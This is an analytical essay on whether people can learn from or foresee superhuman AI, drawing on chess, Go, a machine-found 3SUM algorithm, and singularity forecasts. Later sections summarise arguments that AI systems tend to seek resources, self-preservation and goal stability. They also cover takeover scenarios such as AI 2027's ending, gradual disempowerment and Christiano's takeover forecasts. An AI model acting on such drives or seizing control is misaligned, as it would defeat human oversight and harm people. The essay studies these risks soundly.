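AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its neural network, although the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

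AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers, which a search procedure uses to compare possible continuations. Schut and colleagues collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They then searched for a set of weights, most of them zero, that gave AlphaZero's chosen line of play a higher total than the rejected lines at every step, which they called a concept. Suppose the network used only three numbers, and a position on the chosen line gave (4, 1, 7) while the matching position on a rejected line gave (2, 1, 9). The weights (1, 0, 0) give totals of 4 and 2, so the position on the chosen line scores higher.

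Many of the concepts were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First, for each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving it, trained that version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. Then they kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in every 1,000 remained. The grandmasters saw only ideas that another learner had already learned, so we cannot tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

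The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each tried puzzles from three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
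| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores directly measure how well players could predict its moves. The positions were selected because the right move was hard to find. After studying 12 to 16 examples each, the players went from choosing AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles to choosing it in nearly half.

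The study had no control group of grandmasters who attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations in between. It did include a similar comparison for the machine pupils, and those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The grandmasters may have improved because the second set was easier, or because they had learned only to expect strange answers. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unobvious moves. Still, a player who has just seen a dozen natural moves prove wrong has good reason to distrust the natural move in the next puzzle, whatever concept it involves.

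The statistics are also weaker than they look. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which measures how much that average might vary by chance. But whole-number changes in this pattern cannot have an ordinary standard error below about 0.3. A gain of 0.85 would still be unusual by chance alone, though far less so than the published figure implies.

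The better evidence that people can explain AlphaZero's play comes from individual puzzles. In one of them, a grandmaster with a world title moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. If the pawn had not advanced, this trade would leave White with a lost position. Any chess player can follow this explanation, even though the grandmaster did not find the move.

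Explaining the concept behind the move was harder. Schut and colleagues could describe each plan, but could not say exactly what united the positions that shared a concept. They taught by example so that they didn't have to put the concepts into words. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The grandmaster may have learned it the way people learn to recognise a face they couldn't describe.

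How strange a system seems is a poor measure of how far it surpasses people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a chess model that plays at about grandmaster level. The model's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to between 50% and 65% in its deeper layers. A machine can therefore organise its knowledge in an unfamiliar way without playing better than the best people.

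### What Go players learned

Go provides a much larger sample, and something closer to a control group. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. A year later a stronger version beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

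In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to study more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the players' decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared. Previously unrecorded moves also became more common and were more often good.

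*Computers and chess masters* describes research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' moves had been fairly steady until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The same review reports a natural experiment. Players in the Korean Army had no access to such a program and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

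Better moves do not prove better understanding, because players can copy what they don't understand. They did so long before there were strong programs. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move that had a respectable record of wins, and it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards (Beheim, 2025, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*). The rise in novel moves does not rule out copying, because a move that is new in human games may be one the player saw on a computer. Shin and colleagues write only that the programs may have led people to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

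Beheim's own results suggest that the change was smaller than Ke Jie's remark implies. He analysed the first two moves of 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but no major new family of openings appeared, and by the most recent years the mix was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. Young Japanese professionals had altered the opening far more with their experiments in the early 1930s. This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues, since a game can begin conventionally and depart from known play at move 20. It does mean that much of what people were already playing was good by the standards of a superhuman player.

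*Hybrid social learning* offers similar evidence from 300 years of human Go games. Over the centuries, players' moves increasingly matched those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that taught itself. The match rose steeply after 2017, which looks like learning from machines, but players had been slowly approaching the machine's style before it existed. This history fits Hanson's view that greater minds need not be opaque to us better than it fits the picture of goldfish watching their owner.

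### Explaining a proof that a machine found

In mathematics it is easier to separate checking from explaining. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. Their computer search showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not from 1 to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Another program checked it, so there is little reason to doubt the result, but the proof doesn't show why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

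That search was enormous but not clever, so a proof with a new idea in it is a better test. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) provides one. 3SUM asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. Another standard problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of *n* places, and the textbook method for that takes about *n*³ steps. Despite decades of work, nobody had lowered either exponent. Computer scientists had come to assume that nobody could, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were also hard.

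Alman and Vassilevska Williams lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which refutes both assumptions. The method has no practical use yet, because the speedup of *n*^0.0008 is only about 1.02 even for a list of a billion numbers, and the hidden overhead is enormous.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version to verify and improve some cryptographic schemes that depended on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a faster way to solve the problem, in a session of 16 million tokens, or pieces of text, with no human input. The employee had not foreseen this, and specialists had good reasons to expect the opposite. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed.

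We can learn little about superior minds from this failure of foresight, because a human who discovered the algorithm would have surprised the field just as much. Popper's argument about discoveries implies that nobody could have stated the algorithm in advance.

Explaining the algorithm went much better. Its core is a way of multiplying two tables of numbers, one tall and thin, the other short and wide. Each entry in the result is a sum of products. If only some entries are needed, one can compute them separately, or use a fast method that shares work between entries but produces all of them. The new algorithm starts from a fast method of this kind that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and skips every step that only the unwanted entries require. The difficult part is proving that the remaining steps still share enough work.

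Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, give a shorter argument with weaker exponents. It begins with an identity that needs only school algebra. To find *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂, choose any numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, and add up

(*x*₁ + *p*₁)(*y*₁ + *q*₁) + (*x*₂ − *p*₁)*y*₁
+ (*x*₁ + *p*₂)(*y*₂ + *q*₂) + (*x*₂ − *p*₂)*y*₂
+ *x*₁(*y*₃ − *q*₁ − *q*₂) + *x*₂*y*₃
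− (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃).

Everything cancels except the sum we want. With *p*₁ = 2, *p*₂ = 3, *q*₁ = 4, *q*₂ = 5 and every *x* and *y* equal to 1, the four lines come to 14, 22, −7 and −6. The total is 23, which is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5.

Using seven multiplications to do the work of two can still reduce the total, because the *x*s and *y*s can be anything, and one can choose them so that the first six products also serve other entries in the table. In Karingula and Lovett's rule, each of those six products serves *k* entries. If *k* is 100 and every entry is wanted, the rule needs 1.06 multiplications per entry instead of two. Applying it repeatedly to larger and larger blocks compounds the reduction, and the rest of the proof counts how much of it remains when most entries are unwanted.

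People had help from AI in producing these explanations. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to help with the writing and to check details, and Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications. But a human can follow the finished argument line by line. Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept the machine's central algorithm, replaced another part of its proof with known results, and extended the method to answer queries that arrive one at a time. They also had more complicated algorithms with only slightly better exponents, which they left out for simplicity. If the gap between the best result and the best explainable one grew, people would have to choose between using a method and understanding it.

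The last and most rigorous check came after the paper was finished, when an Anthropic model wrote proofs of the paper's main results for Lean, a program that verifies every step mechanically. Lean can verify a correct formal proof whether or not anyone understands it, so people may still be able to check machine proofs long after they can no longer explain them.

This was also a favourable case, because the two people who explained the algorithm were specialists who had already tried something similar, and the algorithm relied mainly on a mathematical identity humans had known since 1981. A proof built on unfamiliar concepts would be harder to explain. It would also be less likely to appear as a readable paper, so published successes probably make such proofs look easier to explain than they are.

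### Larger gaps and later transitions

Chess, Go and mathematics have a clear standard of success. The grandmasters could take AlphaZero's odd bishop move seriously because they knew what counts as winning and that AlphaZero wins. If a posthuman proposed an equally odd way to run a city, people would have no such record to rely on, and might not agree about what counted as doing well. They could not easily tell whether the proposal was a deep idea, a mistake, or a good solution to a problem they didn't care about.

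The gap in ability is also modest compared with the one Vinge imagined, though it is large in Elo ratings. Beheim reports that no human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. At that difference, the human would expect about six points from 10,000 games. But both players place the same stones under the same rules, and a professional who loses can study the game afterwards and play a little better next time, which a goldfish could not do. People can still learn from current systems, though perhaps slowly, as the early levelling-off in Go suggests. These cases don't show whether people could still learn if the gap were a thousand times larger, supposing anyone could measure it.

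These findings apply to a second singularity only by extension. In Go, one superhuman program has already overtaken another. The version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later, but neither program was trying to understand the other. The machine pupils in the chess study are a closer parallel, because a weaker machine learned from a stronger one. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they handled the chosen concepts at a level that would otherwise have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. If posthumans could learn as directly from their successors, they might catch up with much of what those successors knew.

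However, the pupil in that experiment was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same kind of network, whereas a posthuman's successor might have a quite different kind of mind. The pupil, like the grandmasters and Go professionals, also had a stronger system's moves to learn from, but posthumans trying to foresee a successor they had not yet built would have none.

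## Forecasts that claim to reach past a singularity, and the record of long-range forecasting

Nobody can study how a mind behaves before it exists, so a forecast of the world after a singularity has to start from something that would hold for any mind, however intelligent. Writers have proposed starting from the laws of physics, the usefulness of resources, the logic of competition, and the values that superintelligences inherit from their makers. None of these yields a forecast without further assumptions. The resulting forecast is informative only if some possible event would count against it.

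### Limits that apply to every mind

Some people say that forecasting past a singularity is pointless because anything the laws of physics allow will become possible. Nielsen replied in 1998 that this would still leave a great deal to work out, because we know only part of what the laws allow. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Physicists have good reasons to think this impossible, so we can expect that posthumans won't signal faster than light either. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation that filled it would need at least tens of thousands of years to hold a vote.

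Existing theories may imply further limits. In 1982 two groups noticed that quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.

Nielsen's example from computer science is weaker than he claimed. The problem, called "Succinct Circuit Value", is to find the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of how its parts connect. He wrote that nobody can solve it efficiently, even with a quantum computer, and that this had been proved. In 1998 the proof covered only ordinary computers that follow a fixed procedure. Nobody had ruled out a fast method that used quantum effects, or even one that made random choices, although few experts expected to find one. A forecast that relies on a proof is much safer than one that relies on experts' failure to find a method. Experts had failed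 for decades to find a substantially faster method for 3SUM before Claude found one in 2026.

Nielsen's forecasts have content, since a signal that travelled faster than light would refute the first of them. But they only exclude possibilities, and give little indication of what posthumans will do within the limits. Nielsen wasn't sure that people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even in our own society. He did persuade one important critic, Vinge, who had once suggested that after a singularity any goal a human could state would be attainable if its success could be measured objectively. Vinge conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that would be unattainable.

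### What a superintelligence would want

In his 1998 commentary, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the wave would cross the galaxy in about 200,000 years. The forecast assumes that such travel is feasible, that nobody stops it, and that the superintelligence has a goal that more matter and energy would help it achieve.

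Vinge suggested that we see no aliens because civilisations past their singularity are too strange to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, since a wave of colonisation would be hard to miss. If he is right, the absence of visible aliens suggests that few or no civilisations near us have reached a singularity. Finding an ancient and very advanced civilisation that had never left its own planet would be evidence against his view.

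The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the third of these assumptions in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent can usually achieve more with more energy, matter and computing power, whether its goal is to cure diseases, prove theorems or make park benches. It will also usually achieve more if it stays in existence, improves itself and keeps its current goals. Omohundro therefore expected AI systems with very different final goals to pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

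Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other to a room where the agent can pick any of three others. If we give the four outcomes values at random, the best one is behind the second door three times out of four. For most goals, the second door is therefore the better choice because it keeps more options open, and acquiring resources is another way to keep options open. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021.

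However, developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random, so what is true of most possible goals may not be true of the ones they pick. Some goals are also easy to satisfy. An agent that wants one park bench needs very little wood. It might gather more to make sure the bench survives, but only if it cares about tiny gains in certainty. If capable AI systems with many different goals regularly left useful, easy-to-get resources alone, that would be evidence against Omohundro's argument.

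Bostrom also thought that if several independent agents competed after a singularity, one could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. For example, none would pay more for energy than it would cost to collect their own. But he suspected there might be only one such agent, in which case this forecast would not apply.

Hanson met a similar difficulty on the Extropians list in July 1998, when he offered one of his papers as a mathematical prediction of posthuman behaviour. Dan Clemmensen replied that the paper assumed more than one superintelligence and that they would want to expand. He added that a superintelligence that examined its own mind might conclude that all superintelligences would want to merge.

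A 1996 essay that Vinge attached to his replies imagines a network of billions of minds that constantly join and separate. Vinge compared them to bacteria, which pass genes to one another, so that even the losers contribute to later solutions. Economists predict what agents will do from what each stands to gain, but it is hard to say who gains from a deal if the two bargainers can merge halfway through negotiating it. Vinge introduced the essay as one "possible flavor of unknowability" and added a smiley, presumably because the essay describes in some detail something he considered unknowable.

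Bostrom's most ambitious forecast was about values. He argued that people will either create the first superintelligences or become them, and so can influence what those superintelligences value. Superintelligences will then have the technology to make the world fit those values. Predicting the outcome would only require working out what the most influential people will value when the first superintelligence appears. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis", because each plausible value sets the future on a track towards a world that contains as much of that value as possible. He admitted that such a world might be hard to picture. For example, if the value is pleasure, nobody now knows what arrangement of matter would contain the most of it.

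The track hypothesis assumes that the makers succeed in passing on the values they intend and that those values never change. In his own 1998 commentary, Yudkowsky assumed nearly the opposite, that superintelligences would be better than people at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. He later abandoned this view. If Bostrom was right, a forecaster should study the people who build AI, but if Yudkowsky was right, moral philosophy would be more useful. Neither approach would help if the makers failed and a superintelligence ended up with values nobody chose. Bostrom mentioned this possibility but set it aside as the result of a serious mistake. Such values need not resemble any that people hold, so they would add more tracks than anyone could list.

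### Yudkowsky's objection

In his commentary, Yudkowsky also rejected all forecasts of this kind. He argued that people fill in the unknown with default assumptions, which come from evolution, the large-scale laws of physics or the game theory of mortals, and that "None of these principles survive." In his view, superintelligent design would override what evolution had dictated. He considered large-scale physics wasteful, because a basketball in flight uses septillions of tiny parts that could be computing something more interesting than its path. Game theory requires separate agents, conflicting goals and limited resources, and he questioned whether any of these would remain.

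His doubts about game theory are a good reply to anyone who assumes that posthumans will compete. Bostrom did not assume this, since his economic forecast was conditional. The point about physics doesn't affect Nielsen's argument, because Nielsen's limits come from fundamental laws that would still apply if someone turned the basketball into a computer. For example, the computer could not send its results faster than light.

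Yudkowsky also made forecasts of this kind. He answered the question of what life will be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. But in the same commentary he imagined the Earth and the Sun being turned into computing elements, which makes sense only if superintelligences want more computing power. Omohundro argued ten years later that they would.

### Acting without foresight

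The Elon/Pew Predictions Database records that Vinge told *Wired* in 1995 that things after the singularity are "completely unknowable". By September 1998 he had mostly satisfied Hanson that he did not mean this literally. Bostrom's practical objection applies to people who do mean it literally. If strong unpredictability is true, nobody can say whether a government that pays for safety checks on powerful AI systems makes a good outcome more likely. The only known difference between paying for the checks and skipping them is then their cost, so the government should skip them.

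Our reason to steer the transition cannot refute strong unpredictability, because it depends on expecting steering to help, and we would have no basis for expecting that if strong unpredictability were true. Similarly, wanting to treat a disease does not show that it is treatable.

Bostrom's point works better as advice to people who are unsure whether strong unpredictability is true. Suppose that the effort of steering counts as a loss of 1, that steering would bring a gain of 100 if people could foresee its effects well enough, and that there is a 10% chance that they can. The expected net gain is 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9. With these figures, anyone who is less than 99% sure of strong unpredictability should steer. The possibility that steering blindly will do harm doesn't change this, because if strong unpredictability is true, nobody has grounds to expect harm rather than good.

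Some reasons to act also remain under strong unpredictability, because it applies only to the world after the transition. Someone who values the present world could still try to delay a singularity, since each year of delay gives them another year in a world they know.

In 1993 Vinge took a middle position. He wrote that humans start the process and are free to set its initial conditions, although the right nudge may not be clear. He compared this to the way small things can trigger the largest avalanche. Partial knowledge can be enough to choose those conditions. Ski patrols, for example, deliberately set off avalanches when nobody is below, without knowing where each block of snow will land.

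Roden (2011) raises the possibility that people could foresee a posthuman world accurately and still be unable to say whether it was good. Posthumans might not experience themselves as persisting subjects, and most public ethics concerns the rights, welfare or character of persons, so it would be hard to apply to such lives. People could at least try to avoid outcomes they can judge, such as their own violent deaths.

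### Forecasting a second singularity

Predicting a second singularity contradicts strong unpredictability, because the prediction is a claim about the world after the first. If strong unpredictability is true, nobody can predict that world better than by flipping a coin. Mitchell Porter, another of the 1998 commentators, joked on the Extropians list that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and doing just that. His results were that change would go on accelerating forever afterwards, and that a superintelligence would *not* expand at nearly the speed of light.

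A believer in both claims might answer that we might know posthumans will meet a transition they can't foresee, yet know nothing about what it will bring. Similarly, mathematicians have proved that the decimal digits of π never end, although nobody knows most of them. This answer is consistent, but it gives up strong unpredictability, because knowing that a second singularity was coming would be useful, for example to someone deciding whether to become posthuman. Also, unlike the claim about π, the claim that there will be a second singularity has not been proved.

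Another way to avoid contradicting strong unpredictability is to make the prediction conditional. If posthumans are as bad as we are at foreseeing what greater minds will do, and they build such minds, they will face a singularity of their own. This works only because the prediction leaves open whether any of it will happen.

Someone who accepts weak unpredictability can predict a second singularity without contradiction, but has to defend the prediction with ordinary evidence. The prediction requires at least three things: minds far above the first superintelligences are possible, somebody will build them, and the builders will not foresee the result. If each of these had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the forecast would have a 34% chance of being right. A third singularity that depended on the same three conditions would have a 12% chance. These figures are illustrative, but a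 long series quickly becomes unlikely unless each step is nearly certain.

Omohundro's argument both supports and undermines the second condition. Self-improvement helps with most goals, so posthumans would have a reason to build greater minds. But keeping one's goals also helps with most goals, and a successor that its builders did not understand might work against them. A careful posthuman would build a successor only if it could foresee the results, even if it could not predict the successor's every action. Careful posthumans would therefore be less willing to start a transition that seemed likely to surprise them.

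Competition might force posthumans to start a second singularity anyway. Vinge argued in 1993 that the economic and military advantages of every advance in automation are so great that laws against it merely ensure that somebody else gets it first. The same would apply to rival posthumans, each afraid that another would build the greater mind. A second singularity is therefore more likely in a world of many competing posthumans than in one controlled by a single power, which Bostrom thought was the more probable outcome.

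### How well people forecast decades ahead

Forecasts of posthuman affairs are long-range forecasts, which are hard to judge even when they concern human affairs. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score. Others are precise but impossible to check, for example because nobody reliably measures the quantity any more. A checkable forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The United Nations now estimates it was about 6.2 billion, so the forecast was roughly 3% too high. Von Foerster's doomsday formula gives nearly 7 billion for the same year.

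A futurist's score depends heavily on who marks the predictions. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to mark Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and they rated more than half of them false. The two sets cover different years, but the contrast is a good reason not to let forecasters mark their own work. Some predictions failed in ways that leave little room for argument, such as Kurzweil's 2009 claim, recalled in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40.

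Forecasters also tend to extrapolate whatever is growing fastest at the time. Chislenko pointed out in 1998 that they had moved from population to energy use, then to space travel, then to computing power. He remembered working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge accepted the general point but replied that computing power deserved special attention because it is plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence.

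*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence, because it scores forecasts up to 25 years after they were made. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Another 34 people did the same in 1997 and also judged whether certain borders would change. Over 25 years, the answer was yes to 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%).

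The study used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The last row of the table shows the score for giving every question the same probability, equal to how often such events turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

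| Average Brier score | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Same probability for every question | About 0.08 | 0.13 |

Both groups beat the uniform guess on both subjects, but specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. Errors grew with time for both, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. The samples were very small, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and the forecasters had to answer quickly on a coarse scale. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance".

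These results are evidence against the idea that foresight always disappears within a few decades. They are weaker evidence about a singularity, because much of the forecasters' success came from recognising which countries would stay as they were. In 1997 a specialist could reasonably assume that governments, spies and uranium enrichment would still exist 25 years later. Forecasters looking past a singularity don't know which of their assumptions will still hold.

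Debate doesn't always bring forecasters closer to agreement, either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that included specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on shorter-range questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The groups discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

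Both groups were too cautious on a question that has since been settled. In 2022 the specialists put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 9%, and the superforecasters put it at about 2%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists came closer, but that doesn't mean they are right about extinction, since someone can predict how fast a technology will improve without knowing what it will do to the world.

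### When superintelligence will arrive

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are much easier to check than forecasts of what it will do. In 1998 Michael Lorrey told the Extropians list that nobody would ever reach the singularity, a version of the moving horizon argument. Den Otter replied, in a passage quoted in J. Maxwell Legg's message, that if the singularity begins when superintelligence emerges, it will happen at a definite time.

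Vinge's forecast window of 2005 to 2030 has held up well. He based it largely on trends in computer hardware, and he said that hardware progress leveling off in the early 2000s would count against it. He expected that to happen, and nothing ever to "wake up", if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers thought.

In 1998 Vinge added another sign to watch, how programmers built large systems. If they kept treating the work as ordinary engineering, he would bet against a singularity. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, he thought a singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, began to dominate AI research 14 years later, in 2012.

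Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same window. He asked whether people had learned any more about the world after the singularity and answered "no", but "maybe yes" for the period leading up to it.

By December 2026 nobody had built a superintelligence in Vinge's sense, but his window had four years left and several prominent forecasters expected one within it. However, a 25-year window is easier to get right than a single date, and more precise forecasts have changed a great deal. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

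The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

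Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they consider it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

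The main reason for the change was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On these figures, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the real world five months ahead of the 2027 scenario.

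METR's estimate of the acceleration is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. If AI is still responsible for 80% of the increase, AI makes progress between 1.08 and 2.5 times as fast. At the low end, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. The public report also omits METR's evidence that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. METR may be right, but its forecast changed so much in three months that it could easily change again.

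### What comes after it

Forecasts of the world after superintelligence have no comparable record, because none can be checked yet. They also vary in how far ahead they extend. In 1998 Hanson observed that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants may be very hard to envision after a billion years of improving technology. Vinge's claim was radical because it had that change happening within a few years. If the change takes longer, people may be able to predict much about the first decade after superintelligence but very little about the thousandth decade.

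Kurzweil's predictions for life after the singularity are mostly things people want. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that we will be funnier, sexier and better at music, and will live as long as we like. He also predicts that nearly all-powerful machines will satisfy human desires immediately. This assumes that the machines will have that goal, and Bostrom's tracks diverge on whether they will.

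*AI 2027* allows for that divergence by having two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one, then a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. In the first, companies race ahead, and the AI systems, which do not share their makers' goals, kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the second, developers slow down and keep control of their systems, and people prosper. Both endings have rockets and robots spreading through the solar system, as Bostrom would have predicted, but people benefit in only one of them. The endings show what the writers thought their premises settled and what they thought those premises left open. They are not independent evidence that space colonisation will happen, because the same people wrote both and knew the arguments about resources.

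*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in 2025 by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a forecast that depends less on what superintelligences want. It argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's work, taxes and spending. If AI supplied most of these, people could lose their influence even if no AI system disobeyed its owner. Countries that depend on oil revenue provide a partial test, because their governments rely less on taxing citizens. Many of these governments treat their citizens badly, but Norway is a clear exception, perhaps because it was a democracy before it found oil.

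The AI researcher Paul Christiano forecasts both when rapid AI progress will arrive and what could follow it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano wants developers to pause until they are much better at security and at giving AI systems the goals they intend. Mowshowitz also reports that many people are sceptical. Someone who believed in strong unpredictability could accept Christiano's dates and might even welcome a pause, but would have no reason to think that well-chosen goals would lead to a better world afterwards.
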